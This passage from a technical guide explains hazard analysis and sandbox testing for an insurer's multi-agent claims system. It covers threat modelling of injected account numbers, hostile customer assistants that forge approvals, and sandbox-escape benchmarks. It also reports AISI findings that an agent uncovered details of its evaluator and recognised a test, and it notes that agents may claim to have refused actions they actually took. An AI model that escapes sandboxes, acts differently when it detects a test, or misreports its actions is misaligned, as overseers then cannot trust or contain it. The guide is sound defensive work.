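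A control action is an order, such as the payment agent's instruction to the bank. It is unsafe if it would lead to a hazard in a particular context under worst-case conditions. Context matters because almost no order is wrong in every situation. In the *STPA Handbook*'s example, automatic braking is right when an aircraft lands but hazardous during a normal take-off. An order can be unsafe in four ways.

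| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Not giving the order | It does not pay an approved claim, and a customer goes without heating |
| Giving the order | It pays a claim although the policy had lapsed |
| Giving it too early, too late or out of order | It pays before the assessment agent has deducted an advance |
| Stopping too soon or going on too long | It keeps paying weekly hotel bills after the customer has moved home |

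The last kind applies only to orders that continue over time, so a single bank transfer cannot be unsafe in that way. The question about orders not given might have helped the hospital teams, because it directly addresses omissions.

STPA can also reveal hazards between controllers that each work correctly. The *STPA Handbook* warns that when two controllers act on the same process without communicating, each may make assumptions about what the other is doing. Suppose the assessment agent values a claim at $5,200, so the claim goes to a human handler. The handler agrees on $4,900 with the customer, pays it and corrects the amount in the case file. The payment agent then finds what looks like an unpaid claim below $5,000 and pays it again. An FMEA of the payment agent could easily miss this hazard, because the agent did what its instructions required.

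*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to language-model agents. Reviewers list everyone the system affects, write down what each person values and turn each value into a possible loss. They then ask what behaviour would cause that loss and write a requirement to prevent it. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. An agent that resolves calendar clashes moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues. Reading the calendar and sending an email are harmless on their own, and nobody attacked the system.

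The next step is to turn each requirement into a rule that software outside the agent can enforce. A rule can block an action, require it, allow it without approval or hold it until a person approves it. In the calendar example, one rule keeps private details out of emails to people who are not attending the event. The insurer could block a payment unless the coverage finding and the amount are both newer than the last change to the claim. Doshi and colleagues checked their rules in a mathematical model and found no way to leak private data within the sequences explored. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on working agents.

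Because STPA assumes the worst case, it does not show how likely each hazard is. It also takes a lot of work, which organisations may be tempted to hand to a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) applied STPA to such tools and found hazards in them too. Somebody could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, or the tool could send out a report with known errors. If the insurer drafted the analysis with the same model that runs its agents, the draft could miss the same problems that the agents miss.

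### Threat modelling

In threat modelling, reviewers work out how an attacker could make the system cause harm. IMDA names poisoned memory, misused tools and stolen privileges as common threats to agents. It also recommends taint tracing, in which reviewers mark outside data as untrusted and follow it through every workflow to see which actions it can influence.

For the payment agent, reviewers can start at the bank transfer and work backwards. The agent takes the account number from the case file, where the intake agent copied it from a repair invoice. That invoice was uploaded by the customer or by someone who had broken into the customer's email. The coverage and assessment agents also read the file, but neither is assigned to check account numbers, so an untrusted number can get from the invoice into a bank instruction unchecked. The insurer can prevent this by taking account numbers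 only from a customer record that the agents cannot edit.

Tracing is easier if the data carries labels. Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool declare what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is verified. A program could then block untrusted account numbers from reaching the bank without understanding the invoice. If customers file claims through their own AI assistants, reviewers should also label everything from those assistants as untrusted.

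Threat modelling is a poor way to find mistakes that involve no attacker, such as the handler's double payment or the calendar agent's indiscreet email. A threat model also becomes outdated as attackers find new methods, so IMDA recommends updating it regularly.

### What the evidence says about methods and teams

Using several methods should find more hazards than relying on one. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compares two workshops on a service that monitors patients who take blood thinners. Five people spent six hours on a form of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and listed 72 risks. Five others, with the same mix of jobs, spent two hours on a structured series of "what if" questions and listed 61. Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. Neither list overlapped much with the risks that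 staff interviews, incident investigations and the service's board had already identified.

This may be due to the people as much as the methods. Potts and colleagues cite a study by Shebl and colleagues in which two teams applied the same method to the same process and identified only a few of the same risks. Either way, one workshop will not produce a complete list, so the insurer should add its own complaints and past payment errors to the risks the reviewers identify.

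There is little evidence that mixed teams find more hazards than single-discipline teams, and none of the studies here compared the two directly. The closest is *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre. A facilitator first listed 34 failure modes and sent them to colleagues for scoring. For half of the failure modes, the individual scores differed by more than five points on at least one of the ten-point scales. People from several disciplines then met, removed two failure modes and added four. A meeting of people from one discipline might also have changed the list.

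Other results are less direct. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis* found that professions scored the risks of the same radiation treatment differently, and that differences between the two hospitals' scores often reflected real differences in how they worked. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), teams that saw risks raised by simulated stakeholders listed 21.1 risks on average, compared with 15.6 for teams that saw risks raised by practitioners. But the extra viewpoints came from software, and a longer list is not necessarily better. The hospital teams that overlooked omitted doses also included several professions. The case for a joint review therefore rests mainly on its participants knowing different things about the system, rather than on trials showing that it works better.

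Lack of time is the main practical obstacle. In the trial by Färlin‐Helin and colleagues, staff at a Finnish children's hospital proposed 19 reviews in six months and completed eight. Seven did not take place because the participants had no time. In the completed reviews, teams of three to six people found between five and eleven failure modes in two to four hours. A fuller review takes far longer. *Analyzing and mitigating the risks of patient harm*, a study of handovers from operating rooms to intensive care, involved 13 staff and 32 hours of meetings. An insurer that has only a few hours for a review should begin with the actions that move money.

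### Ranking the hazards

The reviewers will probably find more hazards than the engineers can test at once. Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, describes a simple way to set priorities in another of IMDA's case studies. Dayos replaced its own IT support system with an agent that reads each request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, staff scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

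The answers put each type of request into one of three tiers. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier. For these, the agent proposes a solution and acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer later audits a sample. Another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, went into the middle tier, where the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new software releases.

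Dayos reports that the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rates, so an outsider cannot tell whether the tiers are right. A security specialist might question Dayos's classification of password resets as low in severity and fully reversible. If an impostor obtains a reset, the company can change the password again, but the impostor will still know whatever they read before then.

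The drug company MSD ranks whole agents instead of tasks. According to its case study, it sorts them into five levels of agency, based on factors such as their permissions, their data and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, and those in the middle go through an AI impact assessment. Agents at the higher levels go to the company's enterprise architects, who also test them where appropriate. Before enabling the most autonomous agents, MSD wants software that enforces its policies on every action, which it was still introducing in mid-2026. The insurer could use a ranking like MSD's to decide how thoroughly to review the claims system, and questions like those at Dayos to decide which payments can go out without a person involved.

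The three questions at Dayos leave out likelihood, which is defensible before testing because people estimate it badly. Shebl and colleagues found little relation between the probability scores their teams gave and how often staff had reported the same failures. But ranking by severity alone can hide a small, frequent harm. If the assessment agent underpaid a quarter of customers by $20, the insurer would owe 500 people a total of $10,000 every week. Reviewers should rank the hazards again once sandbox tests show how often each one occurs. Pan and colleagues note that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so reviewers should record the worst plausible loss as well as the average.

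Ranking hazards by severity is useful only if the rank changes what people do. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts four severity levels from a US military safety standard and assigns a response to each. Failures at the top level stop automatic processing. At the second level, a person must review the result before anyone relies on it. Staff check samples of failures at the third level, and software handles those at the fourth.

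In a test with artificial audit documents, this scheme sent only 2% of findings to people, but the monitoring could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones. Faults in how the system's parts fitted together masked the planted errors. The low workload is therefore not evidence that people saw the right cases.

### Writing the hazard log

The reviewers now give every hazard an owner, who should be a named person with the power to change the control. At the insurer, the owner will usually come from the business or technology. Compliance staff check the entries and advise on them, much as the risk team does at PwC Singapore.

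IMDA prefers fixed, software-enforced limits over instructions in an agent's prompt as controls. If an agent should not use a tool, the organisation should remove its access instead of telling it not to use the tool. When the control is itself a language model, Pan and colleagues advise against estimating how often both it and the agent will fail by multiplying their error rates, unless there is evidence that they fail independently.

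Reviewers should base the pass mark on how much failure the business can accept, and write it down before they see any results. Suppose the insurer can accept its invoice check missing one in ten inflated amounts. If testers plant 200 of them, a check that usually stops slightly fewer than nine in ten could still stop 180 by luck, so the reviewers require 190. A check that really stops nine in ten would reach 190 in only about one test in a hundred.

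The log below contains three hazards from the claims example, one from each method.

| | Inflated amount | False account number | Double payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | The case file shows more than the invoice total, but no more than $5,000 | The case file contains an account number that is not the customer's | A handler has paid a claim that the payment agent treats as unpaid |
| **Method** | FMEA | Threat modelling | STPA |
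| **Severity** | Moderate: the insurer loses up to $5,000 | High: a thief receives the customer's money | Moderate: the insurer pays up to $5,000 twice |
| **Reversible?** | Partly, if the customer returns the money | Rarely, once the thief has withdrawn it | Partly, if the customer returns the money |
| **Can a person check?** | Yes, if software picks out the mismatches | Yes, because few customers change accounts | Yes, if software picks out second payments |
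| **Owner** | Claims manager | Head of security | Payment systems manager |
| **Control** | A program compares each payment with the invoice total and holds any that is higher | The payment service uses only the account in the customer record, and staff confirm changes by phone | The payment service accepts one payment per claim unless a handler approves another |
| **Test** | 2,000 artificial claims, 200 of them with inflated amounts | 200 artificial claims with a false account number in an attachment | 400 artificial claims, of which testers acting as handlers pay 200 first |
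| **Pass mark** | At least 190 of the 200 held, and no more than 18 of the 1,800 correct claims | No instruction to pay a false account | No claim paid twice, and the other 200 each paid once |
| **Result** | Not yet run | Not yet run | Not yet run |

Two of the pass marks allow no failures. An ordinary program enforces those controls, so a single failure would mean the agents had found a way around it. The first control is less certain, because a program can misread the total on a crumpled or handwritten invoice. The first and third tests also count correct payments, because otherwise a control that stopped every payment would pass.

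Other participants can improve an entry after its owner drafts it. A claims handler might point out that customers sometimes change banks during a claim, and ask for 50 genuine changes in the second test. A compliance officer might ask the insurer to keep a record of each phone call in case a customer later disputes the change.

Some hazards have no good sandbox test. For example, handlers may start to approve held payments without reading them after months of correct results, and a test with artificial claims cannot reproduce that habit. At the National Academies workshop, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind warned against concentrating on the risks that are easiest to measure. This hazard should therefore stay in the log with an owner and a control, even though it has no test. IMDA suggests tracking how often people overrule an agent and how long they take to decide, since overruling it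 very rarely or deciding very quickly can mean that nobody is really checking.

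## Building the sandbox

The insurer needs a safe place to run the three tests listed in the hazard log. Its engineers have to put 2,600 artificial claims through the four agents, let testers pay some of those claims first, and record every instruction to the bank. They must do this without moving money or opening a real customer's file.

### What to reproduce

According to the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, a sandbox for a multi-agent system has to reproduce the agents, the environment they work in, the channels that connect them and the controls that limit them.

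The environment has to respond to what the agents do. When the payment agent pays a claim, the simulated account balance should fall, and the next agent or person to open the file should find the claim marked as paid. The environment should also be as untidy as the real one. Reid and colleagues warn that structured inputs can hide an agent's trouble with messy ones, and that a shortened tool list can hide its inability to choose between tools. If every test invoice is a clean typed page, the insurer won't learn how the agents handle photographs of crumpled receipts.

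The insurer should test exactly the agents it will launch. Reid and colleagues hold that rewording a prompt or adding a tool effectively makes a different agent. The software around the model matters just as much. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examines 469 runs in which commercial models gave a wrong answer without having used a tool. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in a single response, and the software accepted the answer and stopped without running the call. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% when it used its native format for tool calls. If the insurer tested its agents in one framework and launched them in another, it could miss faults that will affect customers and find others that occur only in the test framework.

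The channels between agents include the message queue, the shared case file and any memory that agents keep from one claim to the next. Timing also matters. In an earlier example, the coverage agent corrected its finding a minute after the payment agent had read the old one. A sandbox cannot produce that failure if it handles one claim at a time and waits for each agent to finish before starting the next. The engineers should let the agents work on many claims at once, at the pace they will have in live use.

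The controls include permissions, spending limits, automatic checks and approval steps. A person or a script has to play the claims handler who approves payments. A script that approves everything immediately costs little, but testers won't see how the agents behave when a claim is refused, questioned or left waiting over the weekend. The insurer could use a script for most runs and real handlers for a few.

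*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) uses a longer checklist of eight components: the system under test, its environment, the boundary, the inputs that testers can vary, the monitors, the means of intervening, the evidence kept afterwards and the residual risk. Engineers can easily forget the residual risk because it consists of what the sandbox leaves out. For the insurer, it would include the chance that handlers stop reading held payments after months of correct results.

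### Replacing live tools

Connecting the agents to live tools would be the most realistic option but also the most dangerous one. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, rule it out for large tests at Dialpad, which sells phone and customer-support software. Live tools limit how many requests they accept, a test could change real customers' data, and many tools have no isolated version for testing.

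The simplest replacement is a stub, a few lines of code that always return the same reply. A stub for the policy database might report every policy as active. Stubs are useful for checking that agents send well-formed requests. Laskar and colleagues consider fixed replies too simple for realistic tests, because the right reply often depends on the customer, the rules and what has already happened. The insurer could not run its double-payment test with a stub for the payment service, since the stub would not have recorded the first payment.

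Recorded responses are real replies that engineers captured earlier and play back when an agent makes the same request. They preserve the real tool's odd formats and error codes, but agents often ask for something that nobody recorded. The simulator in *Firefly* (2026) returns the real reply if a request means the same as a recorded one. If only a small detail differs, such as the file format, a language model writes a new reply based on similar recordings. Any other request produces an error. In total, 78.9% of the replies that reached the agents were exact copies of real ones. The method works poorly for tools such as stock price lookups, whose replies to the same request change over time. It is weakest when an agent does something unexpected, which is what testers most want to see, because the agent receives an error instead of the consequence.

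A language model can also imitate a tool by reading the tool's description and the agent's request, then writing a plausible reply. ToolEmu, by Ruan and colleagues, is the best-known early example, and it let researchers test agents with tools that nobody had built. Later projects have tried to make the imitation faster or more reliable. *GTM* (2025) uses a single model for many tools, changing only the prompt, and handles requests faster than the real services. *SynthTools* (2025) adds an LLM judge to filter out error-prone tool descriptions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) scores imitated replies against real ones, requiring facts to match exactly but allowing some variation in figures that change by the hour. Laskar and colleagues used a language model to imitate 281 of Dialpad's tools. Their imitations take account of earlier requests and can simulate failures.

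The main weakness of this method is in tracking the stored data behind the reply. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models a tool's program code, its data before a request and the request itself, then had them predict the reply and every change to the data. When a request changed nothing, the models were right about the data at least 99% of the time. When it changed something, they were right in only 10% to 23% of cases, or 19% to 25% with reasoning switched on. The errors often didn't show in the replies. On requests that changed three or more items, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in at least half of the cases where they got the data wrong.

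The strict scoring counted a wrong timestamp as a failure, although no model can know exactly when a program would have run. Other errors were harder to excuse. Four models rejected a request to record three valid wildlife sightings for invented reasons, such as an invalid latitude. Newer models may do better, but the insurer should not rely on that for payments. A bank transfer changes a balance, a payment record and the status of a claim. If a language model imitated the bank, it could confirm a payment without recording it, and engineers might then blame the payment agent for paying twice.

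The most faithful replacement is a staging copy, in which the real software runs on separate machines with made-up data. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in VERA, a system for testing agents. Each VERA sandbox has its own email, payment, messaging, code-hosting and web-search services, which keep records so that a program can check afterwards whether a payment went out. Staging copies take work to build and maintain, and a copy that falls behind the live system can mislead testers with no visible sign.

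If the insurer's bank does not offer a staging copy, engineers can write an ordinary program that imitates the bank, but they should study the real service first. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated tools with 50 recorded interactions with Lark, a workplace app, half of which had failed. Simulators based on documentation alone returned generic errors, while those based on observed behaviour reproduced the specific error codes. Replies from the second group were also about three times as close to the real ones on two measures of text similarity. Error codes matter to the insurer because an agent that cannot distinguish a delay from a refusal may send the same payment twice.

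The table compares the options, with a suitable use for each in the claims sandbox.

| Replacement | Cost | Blind spot | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stub | Very low | Replies ignore the customer and earlier actions | A letter service that only confirms receipt |
| Recorded responses | Low, once someone has made the recordings | Requests that nobody recorded, and replies that change over time | Weather records for past storms |
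| Language model as the tool | One model call per request | Changes to stored data, and invented refusals | Repairers who answer questions about an invoice |
| Purpose-built program | Moderate, because engineers must study the real tool | Behaviour that nobody observed | The bank |
| Staging copy | High, because it needs setup and upkeep | Differences from the live system that build up | The policy database and case file |

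Engineers can check a replacement by running the same tasks with the real tool, where that is safe. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* includes a small trial of this kind, with 80 tasks per model. The rates of invented results with the real tool and the replacement would count as equivalent if they were within 10 percentage points of each other, a margin set in advance. The insurer could compare results from its staging copy with those from read-only requests to the live policy database, using the policies of staff who consent.

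### Test data, simulated customers and planted secrets

Synthetic claims describe invented people and events, so they carry little privacy risk, and testers know the right answer because they chose it. But a language model that invents claims from scratch may produce plausible ones that no customer would make. Laskar and colleagues therefore started from about 350,000 real transcripts. A language model extracted the steps human staff had taken, and software grouped similar sequences into 858 workflows. Automatic and expert checks reduced these to 80. The researchers then generated 1,800 scenarios with invented names, phone numbers and email addresses, and selected 500.

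They kept only scenarios that another model, GPT-5.5, could complete. This removes impossible scenarios, but probably also some of the hardest solvable ones. The insurer would do better to keep any claim that an experienced handler can settle.

Masked claims are real claims with names, account numbers and other identifying details removed. They keep the odd spellings and missing pages that synthetic claims tend to lack. Singh and colleagues warn that somebody could still identify a person by combining the remaining details with other information. For example, a claim for a grand piano that fell through the floor of a village hall may identify its owner without a name. If an outside company runs the language model, the masked claims also leave the insurer's own systems.

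Engineers can also replay past claims in the order they arrived, including the rush after a storm, and compare the agents' decisions with those of human handlers. But if the intake agent asks for something that no handler requested at the time, such as a photograph, the recording contains no reply.

Laskar and colleagues had a language model play a customer who could reply to the agent, and gave it a goal and a persona, such as efficient, frustrated or vague. They used the same customer model with every agent, so that only the agent varied. The simulated customer had no tools, so any tool call in the trace had to come from the agent. A conversation ended when the agent solved the problem, passed it to a person or declared it out of scope, or when the conversation reached a set length.

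If customers will file claims through their own AI assistants, the sandbox needs stand-ins for those too. The insurer cannot know which assistants its customers will choose, so it should try several models with different instructions. One stand-in might argue for a higher payment, and another might pass on a forged approval. VERA has a component that could play a hostile assistant. For up to ten turns, it reads the tested agent's replies and tool calls, and rewords its next message if the agent refuses. The stand-ins cover only the behaviour that testers thought to include, and the real assistants will keep changing after launch.

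Testers can detect leaks by planting canaries, which are unique invented details that only certain agents should use, and searching every output for them. In the earlier example of two customers who collide, one driver's file could mention an allergy to a drug that does not exist. If the drug's name appears in the letter to the other driver, an agent has leaked medical information. Feng and colleagues similarly plant an email containing a password when they test for stolen credentials. Searching for exact words will miss a paraphrase such as "the other driver's medical condition", so somebody should also read a sample of the letters.

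### Isolating the network, files and credentials

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs agents in sandboxes to test them for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) classifies isolation by which tools the agent can use, whether it can reach the computer that hosts the sandbox, and what it can contact over the network. AISI keeps the language model outside the sandbox, and software there sends the model's tool calls into the sandbox to run. For ordinary tests, AISI offers containers, which separate programs that share one operating system. For riskier tests, it offers virtual machines, which each have their own operating system and are harder to escape.

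The sandbox's network should block every connection by default and allow only those the test needs, such as one to the language model's provider. Each run should also have its own files, so that one test cannot affect another. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial sandbox from Alibaba Cloud that works this way. Each session has its own virtual machine, files and closed network, and the service destroys them when the session ends. A person can take control during a session, which would let the insurer's testers act as claims handlers.

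Test credentials must not work on live systems, because a network block can fail. An engineer might open a connection so that an agent can reach a supplier's website, and accidentally open one to the bank as well. If the payment agent has a working bank login, it will then pay the artificial claims with real money, but the bank will reject a login that exists only in the sandbox. Singh and colleagues warn that a credential on the host computer can let an agent's actions reach beyond a simulated task. Engineers should therefore create separate accounts for the sandbox and confirm, before any agent runs, that every attempt to use them on the live systems fails.

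Credentials inside the sandbox should also be narrow and short-lived. For example, the intake agent's login should not work on the simulated bank, because it will not work on the real one after launch. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes such limits among the basic components of any agent system.

The sandbox should also hide information about the organisation from the agent. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, staff told an agent, OpenClaw, to find out what it could about its surroundings. They had blocked outside network access apart from connections to language models. The agent still worked out AISI's name, an employee's full name and a timeline of some of AISI's research from details left in the system's settings and records. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found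 other ways to recover the same information. It also concluded that it was in a test, which may lead an agent to behave differently from how it would in live use.

### Observing the agents and testing the boundary

Engineers use sandboxes to see what agents try to do and to test whether the security boundary around them holds. To observe behaviour, they let a bad action appear to succeed. For example, if the payment agent tells the simulated bank to pay a thief, the bank accepts the instruction and the agents carry on. The engineers can then see whether any agent notices, and whether the payment agent sends more money to the same account. To test the boundary, they install the real controls and try to get past them.

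A thousand runs without incident are weak evidence that the controls are strong, because the agents may never have tried to get past them. Equally, a control's success against every attack does not show how often the agents will need to be stopped. Singh and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that high task success in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments for agents that use tools, provides no evidence that permissions would contain an agent with access to real accounts.

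An agent may escape during a test of its sandbox, so the sandbox needs a second boundary around it. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced a benchmark for such tests in March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, the benchmark runs containers inside virtual machines, so an agent that escapes its container is still inside the virtual machine.

The insurer can use one sandbox for both purposes if every tool call passes through a gateway, as in VERA. Testers can add text to a tool's reply or replace it, and VERA's gateway records both the original reply and the one the agent received. The insurer could run its false-account test with the payment control off to count how often the payment agent uses the false number. It could then repeat the test with the control on to see whether any payment gets through.

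Singh and colleagues sort sandboxes into five overlapping types: agent-based, simulation-based, security, digital twin and regulatory. The claims sandbox is mainly agent-based, since agents use tools in an environment that changes as they act. Its invented customers and storms also make it simulation-based, and it becomes a security sandbox when testers attack the controls. If the insurer fed it current data from the claims department, it would become a digital twin. That would keep the workload realistic but add a connection that an attacker could exploit. Singh and colleagues warn that agent-based sandboxes often leave out the legal, privacy and security consequences of an action. At the insurer, a test might count a claim as correctly paid even though the letter to the customer disclosed someone else's injury.

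### Reset, replay and traces

Each run should begin from a known state. If engineers skip the reset, any claim the agents paid in one run will already be marked as paid in the next. VERA starts a new set of services for every run. A language model creates the starting data for a test once, and the system saves each step as a script that later runs repeat exactly. This restores the starting state, but the agents may still make different choices.

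Reid and colleagues note that agents may behave completely differently after several rounds of interaction, so starting every run with an empty case file would hide some problems. The insurer should start some runs from a saved copy of a case file in which the agents have worked for a long time.

Engineers also need to fix and record the version of every model, prompt, tool, data set and piece of sandbox software. Otherwise, as Singh and colleagues point out, a change in the test platform can look like an improvement in the system. Fixing the version is hardest when an outside company runs the language model, because the company may change or withdraw it. The insurer can record the exact model version and run the same small set of claims before each round of tests. A sudden change in the results would suggest that the model has changed.

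For each run, VERA keeps the conversation, the gateway's record of tool calls and the final state of the services. Testers need all three, because an agent may claim to have refused a request after carrying it out, and a tool call may have no effect. The insurer also needs a record of every handoff and every change to the case file, with the time and the agent responsible. Without it, an engineer who finds $4,800 instead of $480 cannot tell which agent wrote the wrong amount. If the tests use masked or replayed claims, these records may contain personal data and need the same protection as the claims.

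### Realism, exposure and cost

Making a sandbox more realistic often makes it more dangerous. Real attachments contain personal data, and information can leak through a connection to a real website. But AISI warns that an agent may recognise a test from its empty surroundings, so removing everything that looks real is also a problem. The insurer can get much of the realism it needs by filling the case file with years of invented correspondence, abandoned drafts and duplicate photographs while keeping the network closed. However, more detail alone does not establish how closely the results match live use.

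Costs rise as the insurer adds agents. VERA, which tests one agent at a time, uses 12 containers for each sandbox. One pass through the insurer's three tests sends 2,600 claims through four agents, for up to 10,400 agent runs. If, for example, each agent run cost 10 cents, one pass would cost up to $1,040 and ten passes up to $10,400. A fifth agent would raise the maximum cost by 25%. If each agent has a current and a proposed version, a fifth agent would also double the number of version combinations to consider, from 16 to 32.

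The models are only part of the expense. AISI says that large-scale evaluation also needs somewhere to run untrusted code and a way to audit calls to model providers. While engineers are developing the payment agent, they can save money by replacing the first three agents with recordings of their output. The final tests must still run all four agents, because a recording cannot react to what the other agents write.

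### The claims sandbox specification

The insurer's engineers and reviewers could agree on the following specification before anyone builds the sandbox.

| Component | Specification |
|---|---|
| Agents | All four, with the models, prompts, tools, memory and software planned for launch |
| Handoffs | The live message format and queue, with many claims in progress at once |
| Case file | A staging copy with the live permissions, filled with invented claims and old correspondence |
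| Policy database | A staging copy with made-up policies, including lapsed ones |
| Customer record | Invented customers and bank accounts, which the agents can read but not edit |
| Payment service and bank | Ordinary programs that track balances and payments, return realistic errors and move no money |
| Test claims | Mostly synthetic, based on real patterns, with some messy attachments and a few masked claims |
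| Customers | A language model with a persona, a goal and no tools |
| Customers' AI assistants | Several models with different instructions, some of them hostile |
| Claims handlers | A script that sometimes delays or refuses, with real handlers in selected runs |
| Controls | The $5,000 limit, invoice check, account check and duplicate-payment block, each with a test-only off switch |
| Tool gateway | Records every call and can delay, alter or block the reply |
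| Planted secrets | Unique medical details and false passwords, with a search of every output |
| Network | Closed, except for a monitored connection to the model provider |
| Files and machines | Separate for each run, and deleted afterwards once the traces are safe |
| Credentials | Valid only in the sandbox, limited to each agent's job and tested for rejection by live systems |
| Stop control | A switch outside the agents' reach that halts every agent and tool |
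| Reset | A script that restores either a new case file or a heavily used one |
| Versions | A saved list for every run, covering models, prompts, tools, data and sandbox software |
| Traces | All messages, tool calls, handoffs, file changes and final records, with times and restricted access |
| Known gaps | Handlers' habits over months, future customer assistants and any bank behaviour that nobody has observed |

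## Running the tests and counting failures

Engineers can trace failures more easily if they test each agent alone, then in pairs, then all four together. If the insurer began by sending all 2,600 claims through the whole system, a wrong payment could come from any of the four agents or from a handoff between them.

### From one agent to the whole system

IMDA recommends checking whether an agent completes its task accurately, follows procedure and asks for human approval when it should, calls the right tools correctly, and handles errors and unusual cases. The insurer can run all four checks at every level.

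| Check | Each agent alone | A pair of agents | All four over many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The assessment agent works out the right amount from an invoice | The payment agent reads the amount that the assessment agent meant | The right customer receives the right sum in the simulated bank |
| Procedure | The coverage agent refuses a claim on a lapsed policy | The assessment agent leaves out items that the coverage agent excluded | Every claim above $5,000 reaches a handler |
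| Tool use | The intake agent opens one case for each form | The coverage agent looks up the policy number that the intake agent recorded | No claim leads to two bank instructions |
| Robustness | The intake agent asks for a better copy of a blurred photograph | The receiving agent holds a claim when a field is empty | The error rate is no higher in the last simulated week than in the first |

Reid and colleagues suggested in 2025 that tests of single agents start with the abilities whose failure would do the most damage to the whole system. In their example of a forecasting agent that misreads a chart, testers would write the same number as "105K", "105,000" and "105.000,00" and record the error rate for each format. The insurer could do this with the dates on claim forms and the totals on invoices.

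The claims sequence has three handoffs, but all four agents share a case file, so testers have six pairs to check. An account number can pass between the intake and payment agents through the file, even though they never exchange messages. For each pair, testers compare what the first agent found with what the second acted on. Reid and colleagues also suggest changing the message format, closing a channel and counting how often agents ask about ambiguous terms. If the assessment agent never asks what "water damage covered" includes, testers have found a weakness even if the amount happens to be right.

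In the full test, customers send new documents, handlers correct entries and agents return to old cases. In 2026, Reid and colleagues advised starting with few agents and a limited set of actions, then adding more as confidence in the controls grows. Some problems appear only after agents have adapted to one another, so the last row of the table compares the first and last simulated weeks.

### Breaking the system on purpose

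Artificial claims may never crash an agent or make two databases disagree, so testers have to cause these faults themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) pairs each type of fault with the behaviour that testers should expect. Writing down the expected behaviour before the test stops people from explaining away a bad result. The insurer's list could look like this.

| Fault | How testers cause it | What should happen |
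|---|---|---|
| Missing agent | Stop the coverage agent halfway through a claim | The claim waits or goes to a handler, and no money leaves |
| Corrupted result | Change the assessed amount from $480 to $4,800 | The invoice check holds the payment |
| Contradictory tools | Show a policy as active in one database and cancelled in another | The coverage agent sends the claim to a handler |
| Delay | Hold back the bank's confirmation for ten minutes | The payment agent asks the bank about the first payment and does not send a second |
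| Compromised peer | Replace the intake agent with one that invents approvals | The payment agent checks each approval against a record that other agents cannot edit |

Testers should first inject each fault separately, so that they know which one caused a failure. *MA-Mesh* (2026) does this with interrupted agents, altered prompts and corrupted messages, then combines all three. The insurer could also face combined faults, because a storm could slow the bank and overload the coverage agent on the same day.

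The largest of these fault-injection studies covers communication between agents. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 29,000 runs, with and without faults, on the same 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, software and office work. In the main experiments, faults reached their target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed. The researchers excluded another 318 runs that ended before the fault could take effect. Counting these as runs that withstood a fault would have overstated the systems' resilience.

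The hardest faults to notice left a message readable but incomplete. When a well-formed message was missing part of the evidence, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate warning, whereas every failure with a complete record gave an immediate warning when the same message never arrived. The insurer should therefore test partial messages as well as missing ones, for example by deleting the list of excluded items from a coverage finding and leaving the rest intact.

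Zhou and colleagues also found that how the agents were arranged mattered more than which model they used. Agents in a single chain completed 3.3% of tasks despite a fault. When a second path carried the evidence directly to the agent making the final decision, they completed 53.0%. In a matched comparison, adding this path rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%.

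The experiment favoured the second path by giving it a copy of the evidence made before the fault. The researchers also counted some runs with correct answers as failures because the required evidence had not arrived. The 3.3% is therefore a poor forecast for the claims system, although that system is also a single chain. The insurer can test whether its invoice check still works when the assessment agent's entry is wrong. The check can do so only if it reads the invoice itself.

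Other research is more encouraging about groups of agents. *ResMAS* (2026) reports that a multi-agent system is more resilient than a single agent when agents fail at random, and that more agents and more links help. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) studies Byzantine faults, in which a faulty agent may send anything, including false messages. It reports that groups of language-model agents are more reliable than groups of traditional software agents. But its proposed defence gives more credible agents more weight when the group forms a consensus. The insurer's agents do not decide together, so the others cannot outvote a compromised intake agent.

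A test that simulates a customer's assistant can show whether the payment agent accepts a forged approval, but not how often real assistants will forge one. Reid and colleagues distinguish what an agent can do (its capability) from what it tends to do (its propensity), and note that testers must rely more on capability when they know less about the conditions of live use.

### Measuring what happens to a fault

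Reid and colleagues recommend measuring whether the whole system contains, amplifies or recovers from each fault. A fault is contained if it causes no harm outside the system. Some runs would have failed anyway, so Zhou and colleagues consider only tasks that succeeded without the fault:

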